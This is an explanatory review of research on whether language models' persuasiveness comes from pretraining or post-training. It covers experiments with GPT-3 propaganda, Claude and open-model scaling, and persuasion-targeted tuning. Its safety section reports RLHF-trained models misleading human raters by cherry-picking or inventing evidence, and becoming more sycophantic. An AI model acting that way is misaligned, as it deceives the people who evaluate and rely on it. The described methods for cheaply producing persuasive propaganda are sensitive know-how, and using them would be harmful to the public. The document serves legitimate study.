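# How much of a language model's persuasiveness comes from pretraining and how much from post-training

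## How models are trained and how their persuasiveness is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn statistical patterns from text and use them to write more of it. Since 2021 researchers have tested whether these models can change people's opinions, and found that they can. In these studies, people read a model's arguments or talk to a model, and then give their opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which the average version of the conversation with a model moved opinion on a political issue by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

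Those results don't show how much of the skill a model learns in pretraining and how much in post-training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it written to persuade. In post-training, they train it further to be a useful assistant, and occasionally someone trains it to persuade.

### The stages of training

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, list web pages, textbooks, academic papers and program code among the usual training data, with web pages often making up a large share. A model with only this training is called a base model. It has not been trained to be correct, helpful or convincing, except where that made the next token easier to predict.

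Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example instructions. This training counts only the model's errors on the answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model to make replies that the reward model scores highly more likely.

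These same methods can train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations and also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's views. A reward model can be used to pick the best of several replies, which leaves the language model unchanged, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

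If a model persuades better after any of this, there are two possible explanations. It may have learned something new. Or it could already argue that way, seldom did, and now does so more often, which researchers call elicitation. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of the training method does not settle which of the two happened. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal result of training under that penalty has a simple form:

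new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the reward term is multiplied by the starting model's probability, a reply that the starting model would never write stays at zero whatever its reward, while a rare reply can become common. Suppose a forceful, evidence-heavy kind of reply starts out at 1 in 100. A reward advantage of about 4.6β over the other replies is enough to make it half of the model's replies. The model would seem very different to a user, even though the starting model could already write every one of those replies.

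A language model gives nearly every string of words some probability above zero, so Li and Liu ask what it can produce within a realistic number of attempts. A single sample will usually miss a reply that has a 1-in-100 chance, but a hundred samples will include it at least once about 63 percent of the time. Training that makes such a reply frequent counts as elicitation. Training counts as creation when it lets the model produce something that ordinary sampling would not have found, for example because it takes a long run of individually unlikely steps. Imitation can also do this, since a weak model trained on a stronger model's conversations may pick up moves it would never have made alone.

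Ordinary test scores cannot show whether training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can look identical before training, and that scores can improve with more data in both. They propose a measure that compares the model's error on each training example when it first sees it with the trained model's average error on new examples, then adds up the differences. The total estimates how much generalizable information training put into the weights. Persuasion experiments measure changes in people's opinions, so they give only indirect evidence of whether an ability is new. The distinction matters in practice because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an existing ability, whereas teaching a new one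 takes more information.

### Why base models are hard to test

Comparing a model's persuasiveness before and after post-training is difficult, even if it is asked to argue the same case both times, because a base model treats a request as text to continue. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model given a question about the capital of France may respond with a question about the capital of Germany. Similarly, a request for a persuasive essay on pensions could produce a list of further essay titles or a marking scheme.

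Chan and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than format. Good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, followed by explanations of the mistakes. A base model that reproduces this pattern is predicting text well, so its wrong answer is not a failed attempt at the right one. Their argument is about tests of reasoning, but it also applies to persuasion. Human writing is full of weak arguments, so a weak essay from a base model is poor evidence that the model could not have written a strong one.

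In an extreme case, all ten base models tested in *ContractBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, scored 0 percent on its 33 tasks, including one with 72 billion parameters (another word for weights). Every task required the model to call a software tool in a set format, and base models have no such format. Their scores are therefore very weak evidence of what else they knew.

Researchers can get around this difficulty by writing the opening of the desired text and letting the base model finish it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this method with the base versions of two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had extracted an internal direction associated with behaving like an assistant from the tuned versions. When they steered the base versions along it, the models tended to complete self-descriptions in the voice of helpful kinds of people. The researchers infer that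 the assistant character mostly derives from human characters already present after pretraining. The finding concerns persona in two models rather than persuasive skill, but it suggests that a base model has learned more than a bare request reveals.

Persuasion researchers have mostly chosen a different remedy, giving each model some ordinary tuning first. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, tuned 22 open models on the same 10,000 general examples because untuned models were less able to complete a persuasion task consistently. They wanted models that would comply with the request but had no special training in politics or persuasion. The drawback is that the results reflect the combined effect of pretraining and light chat tuning.

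The word "base" means different things in different studies. In the 2024 paper, a base model has had pretraining only. In the 2025 study, by several of the same researchers, "Base" means a model without persuasion training. This includes open models that the team had already tuned on 100,000 general conversations, and commercial models such as GPT-4o as their developers released them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) also calls its starting point a base model, though that model is an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 further modified to refuse less. A chat model without persuasion training is better called "the untreated version". A gain over the untreated version measures what persuasion training adds to a chat model, but not how much chat tuning had already added to pretraining.

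### The standard experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study is a good example of how these studies work. Participants recruited online rated their agreement with three statements about one political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to a control group or to a conversation with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same three statements again.

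The persuasive effect is the treated group's average final opinion minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp). Suppose both groups start at 50, and the treated group ends at 60 and the control group at 51. The effect is 9 pp, because one point of the treated group's movement would have happened without persuasion. People waver, and answering a question twice can shift the answer. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the groups are alike, on average, in everything but the conversation. An effect of 9 pp is an average movement along the opinion scale, and does not mean that 9% of people changed sides.

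Measuring each person's opinion beforehand is optional and mainly makes the estimate more precise. In the 2024 experiment, 25,982 Americans read either one message of roughly 200 words or nothing, and gave their opinion only afterwards. The answers of the control group, who read nothing, served as an estimate of what the readers would otherwise have said.

Format, timing and dropouts all affect how these results should be interpreted. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further than a written message from the same model, so effects measured with conversations and with written messages are not directly comparable. Most studies measure opinions again within minutes. When the 2025 team followed up with people who had talked with GPT-4o after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. Dropouts can bias the results if more of them leave one group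 than another, even when participants were assigned at random. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment. The main results held when the team reran its analysis on the assumption that these people had not changed their minds.

Many studies use a simpler measure, asking readers how convincing a text seems or which of two texts is more persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), treats such ratings as indirect evidence, since a reader can admire an argument and keep the same opinion. It describes experiments by Matz and colleagues in which tailoring messages to a reader's personality had smaller and less consistent effects on behaviour than on how persuasive the messages seemed. Using a language model to rate the texts does not help much, as Durmus and colleagues, also cited in the survey,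 found that a model's persuasiveness scores matched real shifts in human opinion poorly.

Other researchers replace the listener with a model. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), for instance, measures success by how far a simulated receiver's belief moves. This is fast and allows far more trials than any survey budget would. But simulated listeners can give misleading results. Noels and colleagues report a case from Doudkin and colleagues in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would noticeably improve people's environmental habits, but real participants showed no significant change. Experiments with human listeners deserve much more weight as evidence of how a model can affect human opinion.

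A gain in persuasiveness can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage of the original effect. In the 2025 study, filtering the replies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the persuasion reward model raised its effect from about 6 pp to about 9 pp. That is a gain of 3 points, or 50 percent, which sounds much larger. The same 3 points added to a 12-point effect would be a gain of only 25 percent. *How do AI models persuade?* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, reports that a prompt stressing facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. The underlying effects were 10.60 and 8.34 pp, a difference of just over two points. Percentages are useful for comparing methods, but only points show how far opinion moved. Some papers, including that of Dalmiere and colleagues, use standard deviations, which can be converted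 into points only if one knows how widely people's answers varied.

### Why the question matters for AI safety

RLHF trains a model to produce responses that human raters approve of. If the model has learned from human text how people win agreement, it could earn reward by using the same techniques on the raters, even if nobody intended to train it to persuade.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then applied RLHF. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more answers, although the model was hardly more accurate. With one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. (The abstract gives this increase as 24.1%, meaning percentage points.)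 The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of this, but time pressure is common in real rating work. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF similarly raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive mathematically when RLHF makes an undesirable behaviour more common, using the example of agreeing with a user's false belief. The behaviour increases if it is more common among the starting model's replies that the reward model scores highest than among its replies overall. This requires that raters' preferences favour agreement and that the starting model already endorses the false belief often enough for RLHF to have something to amplify.

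## 2021 to 2023: GPT-3, a model with no assistant training

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It had 175 billion parameters, and its training text included about 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Early users worked with the model much as pretraining had left it, so the first persuasion experiments come closest to testing pretraining by itself. Researchers designed them for a different purpose, to find out whether propagandists could use GPT-3.

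### Short messages about Afghanistan and China

In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. Its researchers tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, such as repeating a theme in many short posts or rewriting a news story with a new slant. To test persuasion, they had the model write short messages for and against two policies, withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. People chose which messages to use in a survey of about 1,700 respondents.

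*Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021), a conference presentation by two of the researchers, shows some of the messages. One calls sanctions "senseless self-harm" and warns that China will cooperate less on climate change. Another argues for withdrawal from Afghanistan, saying the war has put the United States in debt and deprived Afghan children of a generation of their lives. A message on the other side says that many problems remain in Afghanistan but that the United States still has an interest in its stability. The messages shown are one to three sentences long and read like comments under a newspaper article.

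The messages changed respondents' positions on both issues. In CSET's most striking example, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five messages. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021), a news report on a public event with the researchers, gives a smaller figure: readers of the anti-sanctions messages were 50 percent more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. Both figures are relative, so the absolute change is unclear. A doubling could mean a rise of 10 percentage points, from 10 to 20 percent, or 30 points, from 30 to 60 percent. Micah Musser, one of the researchers, said at the event that nobody knew how long the effects would last.

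The survey tested GPT-3 together with its human operators, who wrote the prompts and chose the messages. Musser said the best results came from fast feedback between a person and the model. The model probably had no instruction tuning, since CSET calls it simply GPT-3, but this isn't certain because OpenAI was already testing versions tuned to follow instructions.

CSET found that some fine-tuning made GPT-3's longer stories more consistent. Andrew Lohn said at the same event that a small dataset and half an hour of training were enough to make a GPT model write like the New York Times. Such limited training probably brought out a style the model had already learned from the web. The researchers did not report whether the extra training also made the text more persuasive.

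### Propaganda articles written from three examples

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran a larger and better documented experiment, published as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They began with six real articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. They used whole articles rather than tweets to make the test harder for GPT-3, because language models usually write worse as a text gets longer.

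A base model does not reliably produce an article on request, so the researchers used few-shot prompting, which means including examples of the desired output in the prompt. Each prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated topics, to set the style and structure, and one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point. GPT-3 then continued the text with a new title and article. The researchers collected three articles on each topic, eighteen in all, and discarded any shorter than 686 characters or longer than 1,936 to roughly match the lengths of the human-written articles.

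When a prompt contains three complete propaganda articles and the main point of a fourth, a likely continuation is another article of the same kind. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever GPT-3 added to the argument came from pretraining or from imitating the examples in the prompt.

The paper names the model as "GPT-3 davinci" and does not describe its training. OpenAI's documentation page for davinci-002, a later replacement, lists the original davinci as a base model and states that the company's base models "are not trained with instruction following". Versions with that training had other names, such as text-davinci-001. This is good evidence that Goldstein and colleagues tested a base model, but it depends on the name given in the paper.

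The survey included 8,221 American adults. The researchers reduced each original article to a one-sentence claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border, or that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Each respondent first rated four of the six claims without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the control data. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims.

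| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all eighteen | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's articles raised the share of people who agreed or strongly agreed by 19.1 percentage points, and the human-written originals raised it by 23, so the base model had about 83 percent of the human writers' effect. Because these figures measure a share of people, they are not comparable with the 9.4-point average movement in the 2025 conversations. Goldstein and colleagues also scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and found a similar pattern.

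For the edited prompt, the researchers replaced the excerpt from the original article with their own plain statement of the claim and corrected the English in the three examples. With this prompt, the same model came within a point of the original propaganda's persuasiveness. How persuasive a base model seems therefore depends partly on how well someone writes the text it continues.

The human articles were a fairly easy standard to match. They contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7 percent of their readers found them trustworthy, while 52.4 percent thought they were well written. GPT-3 did at least as well on both measures. Goldstein and colleagues asked about trustworthiness and writing quality partly because their design might have favoured the model. If they had misread the main point of an original article, they would have given GPT-3 the wrong claim and then tested readers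 on it, even though the original was not written to support that claim.

### Why agreement rose so much

A 19-point rise from one short article is surprisingly large, and the choice of topics probably explains much of it. Few Americans would have had a firm view on whether sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. In a review that borrows the paper's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Stafford praises the study's research practices but doubts that it shows much persuasion. Respondents read that something was true and a moment later had to say whether they agreed. A person with no stake might reasonably answer that it could well be true because they had just read it. Stafford also doubts that people clicking through a paid survey cared much about the issues or would have acted on their answers.

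The results give this objection some support. Two of GPT-3's eighteen articles did not make the claim, and excluding them raised average agreement from 43.5 to 45.6 percent. Since those two articles were a ninth of the total, they must have scored about 19 points below the others on the same topics to lower the average by 2.1 points. That gap is nearly as large as the average effect. Articles that omitted the claim therefore seem to have had very little effect, and much of the effect of the others may have come from stating the claim in the form of a news story. Another control group that read only the claim, with no argument, would have shown how much the writing added.

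Stafford reprints one of GPT-3's drone articles, which shows what readers were responding to. It opens with the claim that 80 percent of American drone attacks have targeted civilians, and attributes a count of 966 civilian deaths in Pakistan to an investigative organisation. It also gives two incompatible death rates for drone attacks, an average of seven people a month and four a week. The model had learned how a factual news report sounds, and supplied precise numbers and a named source without keeping the numbers consistent.

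Stafford's objection applies less strongly to the comparison between GPT-3 and the original propaganda, because respondents' ignorance and compliance helped both. It still weakens the comparison, because if any competent article that states the claim gains about 20 points, a model can match a human propagandist without being especially good at argument. The experiment shows that pretraining, with three examples to imitate, was enough to produce competent propaganda on unfamiliar subjects, but it could not show whether the same model would change minds on a subject that people knew and cared about.

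CSET's survey comes closer to that because withdrawal and sanctions were live political questions, but people had chosen the messages it used. Neither experiment involved conversation. A base model is poorly suited to conversation because it only continues a transcript, so it may write the listener's next line as well as its own.

### GPT-3 after instruction tuning

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested later members of the GPT-3 family on familiar American policies in November and December 2022. Their models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and both had already had post-training. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning from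 human feedback. (The names invite confusion. The davinci-002 of OpenAI's documentation is a different model, with no instruction tuning.)

These models no longer needed examples, so Bai and colleagues just asked for a message of about 200 or 250 words to persuade a reader to agree with a stated policy. They gave members of the public the same request and offered a $100 bonus to the most persuasive writer. In all three experiments, participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. The control group read something unrelated, such as a history of skiing.

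The effects were much smaller than those found for propaganda. Messages from text-davinci-002 raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.62 points more than the control text, and human-written messages raised it by 3.36. For an assault weapons ban, messages from text-davinci-003 raised support by 1.81 points and human-written messages by 2.35. Neither difference between model and human was statistically significant. In a third experiment, messages from text-davinci-003 on four other policies, including a carbon tax, had an effect of 3.15 points.

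The first two numbers come from different policies, and the human writers also had less success with assault weapons, so the numbers don't show that reinforcement learning made the model less persuasive. It is fairer to compare each model with people writing on the same topic. Measured that way, text-davinci-002 had 108 percent of the human effect and text-davinci-003 had 77 percent, with wide uncertainty around both, while the untuned davinci had 83 percent. Instruction tuning produced no obvious large gain. This comparison is rough, though, because the human writers were covert propagandists in Goldstein and colleagues' study and members of the public competing for a prize in Bai and colleagues'.

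Tuning made the model easier to use, since one sentence of instruction replaced three sample articles. It may also have given the model a style of its own. Davinci imitated the propaganda in its prompt, while the tuned models, which had no examples to imitate, wrote more analytically than people did and almost never used the word "I". Readers thought whoever wrote the models' messages was better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, and over 94 percent of readers did not suspect a machine. No base model wrote about the same policies, so we cannot tell from Bai and colleagues' results how much of this style came from pretraining.

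As far as one review shows, nobody has repeated the test with a newer base model. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for experiments up to May 2025 that compared models with human persuaders. Seven met their criteria, and they list the model as davinci only for the study by Goldstein and colleagues. Their search would have missed any study of a base model that had no human comparison.

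Hölbling and colleagues' analysis cannot isolate the effect of tuning because it puts untuned davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in a single category, GPT-3.x. After adjusting for topic and format, they estimate that this category was more persuasive, relative to human writers, than GPT-4 models were. They advise considerable caution, with good reason, because the calculation fits six coefficients to twelve results.

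*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes several other early experiments, which addressed different questions. In one, by Spitale and colleagues, 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, and were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. Mistaking a false tweet for a true one is related to persuasion, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

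### Choosing the best of several texts

Goldstein and colleagues' highest figure, 52.7 percent, includes only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic. The figure for the original propaganda was 47.4 percent. Stafford dismisses this comparison because discarding the weakest articles is bound to raise the average. There was only one original per topic, so none could be discarded. The researchers also chose the most persuasive articles using the same survey answers they then reported, so some may have scored highest only because of which readers they happened to get.

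Luck probably explains only a small part of the gain. If the survey divided its readers evenly among the articles, each article had roughly 390 readers. At that sample size, chance would put the best of three equally persuasive articles about 2 points above their average. The actual gain was 6.3 points, from 46.4 to 52.7. Some of GPT-3's articles were therefore more persuasive than others, but a propagandist would have needed a similar survey to identify them.

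Human judgement is a much cheaper way to choose, and Bai and colleagues tested it. They asked 300 people per experiment to read five of the model's messages and select the one most likely to persuade, then showed the selected messages to new participants. Across the two experiments, the selected messages moved opinion by 0.94 points more than unselected ones, just short of statistical significance (95 percent confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88). If the gain is real, it is useful, since the unselected messages moved opinion by less than 3 points on average. But people seem to be much better at noticing that an article has missed its point than at predicting which of several sound messages will change someone's mind.

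GPT-3 wrote every article in the 52.7 percent group from its pretraining and a prompt, so the result shows that the base model could write articles well above its average in persuasiveness. Four years later, researchers used a reward model to choose among candidate replies during a conversation, without a survey for each one. In the meantime, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) listed as an unknown whether a model engineered for influence would be more effective than a generic one, and raised the possibility that a propagandist could adapt a smaller model for the purpose.

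## 2024: Larger models with the same ordinary tuning

By 2023 language models had become better at most tasks as developers made them larger, and many people expected persuasion to follow the same pattern. In October of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reprints. OpenAI also made persuasion a category in its new safety framework. Under the rules that The Decoder describes, the company could release a model only if it rated the remaining risk as medium or lower, and could not develop a model it rated critical. (OpenAI changed course in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that it chose to handle these risks through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.)

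Larger models generally predict text better, but it was far from certain that they would also be steadily more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that particular skills change with model size in many different ways, and some get worse before they improve. Persuasion was also hard to track because measuring each model's persuasiveness requires a survey of real people.

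### Anthropic's comparison of Claude models

In April 2024 Anthropic published a comparison of five of its Claude models. Two were small, fast models (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku), and three were larger models from successive generations (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, two opposing claims on each of 28 topics. Anthropic chose topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Three people also wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author.

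The study included 3,832 people. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and then rated it again. In both groups of models, each new generation shifted opinion more than the one before. Human writers shifted opinion the most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. Most readers' ratings either stayed the same or rose by one point.

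As a control, Anthropic had some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers hardly changed. Careless answering is therefore an unlikely explanation for the shifts on other claims. However, no group rated those claims twice without reading an argument, and some participants may have changed their ratings out of politeness. As Anthropic acknowledges, a reader with no firm view on space ethics might move up a point because the researchers seem to expect it. Such a bias would probably raise every model's score, so it would affect the ranking less than the scores themselves.

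Anthropic described the results as a scaling trend, in which larger and more capable models are more persuasive. But Claude 3 Opus may have differed from Claude 2 in size, pretraining data and post-training, and Anthropic has not published the sizes. The results could have looked the same if Anthropic had only become better at training assistants to write clear arguments. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus offer a cleaner comparison because they belong to the same generation, but outsiders can't tell whether their post-training was the same.

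### Twenty-four models on ten issues

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their 22 open models the same ordinary tuning. The models came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon) and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The 10,000 tuning examples came from GPT-4 Alpaca, a public dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the answers. The researchers first removed refusals and any mention of being an AI. They then trained each model on the examples three times using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The study also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus in the form their developers had released.

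Because the 22 open models all had the same tuning, differences between them must come from pretraining or from how well each model learned from the tuning.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American political issues, 720 in all. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, tightening the border and letting terminally ill patients end their lives. The prompts were plain requests for a persuasive argument. The researchers took the issues from an earlier experiment in which short messages had changed people's minds, and reused ten of its human-written messages as a benchmark. Of the 25,982 American participants, about three-quarters read a message from a model, 5 percent read a human message and the rest read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

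A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). Larger models did better, and the relationship was close to a straight line when the researchers put size on a logarithmic scale. For two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the fitted line gives:

difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so a model ten times larger should be about 2.9 points more persuasive (confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3). Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points. Returns diminish because each further gain of 2.9 points takes ten times as many extra parameters as the last. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 63 billion, and going from 70 to 700 billion adds 630 billion.

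In their June 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues called this a log scaling law and described an "imminent ceiling" on the returns to size. A logarithmic curve keeps rising without limit, so the scaling law alone did not support a ceiling. The journal version, published in March 2025, added a comparison of several curves that was not originally planned. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off. If that curve holds beyond the models in the sample, then compared with a model of 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than 1 point more persuasive and one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive.

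The evidence favoured the log-logistic curve over its rivals, but not overwhelmingly. Under a power law, which keeps rising, future models could gain as much as 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well each curve predicted a model left out of the fit. The average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.51 for the power law, though another standard measure of fit separated them more clearly. The team also had to guess the sizes of the two commercial models and assumed 300 billion parameters for each, while unconfirmed reports put them at around 1.7 trillion. The larger figure would make the levelling off sharper.

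Direct comparisons also suggested that persuasiveness was leveling off as models got larger. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. But only about 350 people read messages from each of the smaller models, so these comparisons could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. The developers' own tuning may also have made the commercial models less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think this unlikely, because deliberately weakening persuasion would probably damage a model's writing and argument in general, and both models produced the political messages when asked. It is harder to rule out an unintended loss, for instance from training a model to sound balanced.

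Once the researchers had accounted for model size, persuasiveness varied more between individual messages (an estimated standard deviation of 3.42 points) than between models (0.98 points). If someone could identify the best of three messages that varied this much, they would gain about 2.9 points over the average, the same as from using a model ten times larger. The real gain would probably be smaller for a good model, because some of the variation comes from small models' botched messages. Still, the variation suggests that these models could already write messages well above their own average, as GPT-3 had done in the propaganda experiment.

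### Why the larger models did better

The researchers tested whether message length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, or the amount of moral and emotional language could explain the larger models' advantage. None of these significantly predicted how persuasive a model was.

Task completion, a much cruder measure, did predict persuasiveness. A message earned one point for mostly correct English, one for staying on the assigned topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 agreed with their scores 96 percent of the time, and it scored the full set. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo had perfect scores. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion.

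Differences in reliability alone could produce a gap between models. Suppose two models write equally good arguments, each worth 8 points, but the smaller one drifts off topic or argues the wrong side in a quarter of its messages, and those have no effect. The smaller model would average 6 points, so the larger one would look 2 points more persuasive, even though the smaller model's successful messages were just as persuasive. GPT-3's two off-target propaganda articles lowered its average in the same way.

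If this is the main reason larger models did better, there is little left to gain from it, because the best models in 2024 already completed the task every time. This was the preprint's main argument for a ceiling on persuasiveness.

The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Task completion and size rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. The task completion score might also be a proxy for something the researchers didn't measure, such as how much a model knows about the issue. Nor did they count the factual claims in the messages, and the number of such claims later turned out to be closely linked to persuasion in conversations. The researchers wrote in the preprint that task completion appears to account for the larger models' advantage, but in the journal version they wrote only that it may.

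Even with these doubts, the finding means that much of the 2.9-point slope may reflect how reliably a model follows instructions rather than how good an argument it can make. That reliability depends partly on tuning.

### Ten thousand examples against Meta's own tuning

The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from a pilot study that Hackenburg and colleagues ran to choose their tuning data. They tuned three copies of one pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, each on 10,000 random examples from a different public dataset (GPT-4 Alpaca, OpenOrca or ShareGPT). All three datasets cover a wide range of topics and tasks. Meta, the developer of Llama, had tuned a fourth version with its own extensive and largely private methods. Each version wrote 30 persuasive messages, which the researchers tested in an experiment with 2,325 participants and the same design as the main one.

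The researchers found no significant difference between the four versions. As far as they could tell, tuning on 10,000 ordinary examples had made the model as persuasive as Meta's tuning had.

Ten thousand examples is very little training. If each contained 500 tokens, the set would total 5 million. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, Qwen1.5-7B, a model of the same size from the main experiment, was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, or some 800,000 times as many. The model almost certainly learned the case for abolishing the electoral college, or the usual objections to privatising veterans' healthcare, from pretraining rather than from so small a set of general instructions. The tuning mainly taught it to produce an argument when asked. In Li and Liu's terms, this looks more like elicitation than creation.

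It also means that anyone with a free pretrained model could cheaply make it persuasive with this much tuning. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore conclude that more people than previously assumed might be able to use language models for influence campaigns.

The experiment does not show that pretraining supplies the entire skill, mainly because it did not include an untuned version of Llama 2. It compared a little general post-training with a lot, so it cannot show how much the first 10,000 examples contributed. An untuned model with a well-designed prompt, like the one Goldstein and colleagues gave GPT-3, might have done nearly as well or much worse.

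GPT-4 wrote the answers in GPT-4 Alpaca, and the other two datasets also consist largely of text from OpenAI's models. Llama 2 may therefore have learned something from a stronger model about how to organise an argument, as well as how to follow instructions. Similar results across the three datasets do not rule this out, because the datasets share that source. A dataset of answers by ordinary people would have been a better test.

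The comparison was also not very precise. If the pilot divided its participants evenly between the four versions and a control group, each group had about 465 people, and the pilot could have missed a difference of two or three points, roughly half the average effect in the main experiment. The pilot makes it unlikely that Meta's tuning added much, but it doesn't show that the versions were equally persuasive, and it tested only one model.

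Neither the pilot nor the main experiment was designed to make a model as persuasive as possible. Both used simple prompts, showed each reader one short message, and used models that had not been trained to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 points under these conditions and noted that training for persuasion might raise it. They also suggested that 200 words may be too few to reveal how persuasive a large model can be. In their later experiments with British participants, messages of that length from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points. But they reported in 2025 that conversations kept getting more persuasive with scale, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

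## 2025: Post-training aimed at persuasion

In their next study, Hackenburg and colleagues used post-training to make models more persuasive, and compared the gain with the gains from larger models, better prompts and personal data. They released a preprint in July 2025, and the journal Science published the study in December.

The three experiments ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political positions. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and according to the accepted manuscript, 42,357 different people took part. Returning participants had already read a debriefing that explained the purpose of the research, which may have made some of them warier. Random assignment should have spread them evenly across the conditions, so this is a bigger problem for estimating the absolute size of the effects than for comparing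 models.

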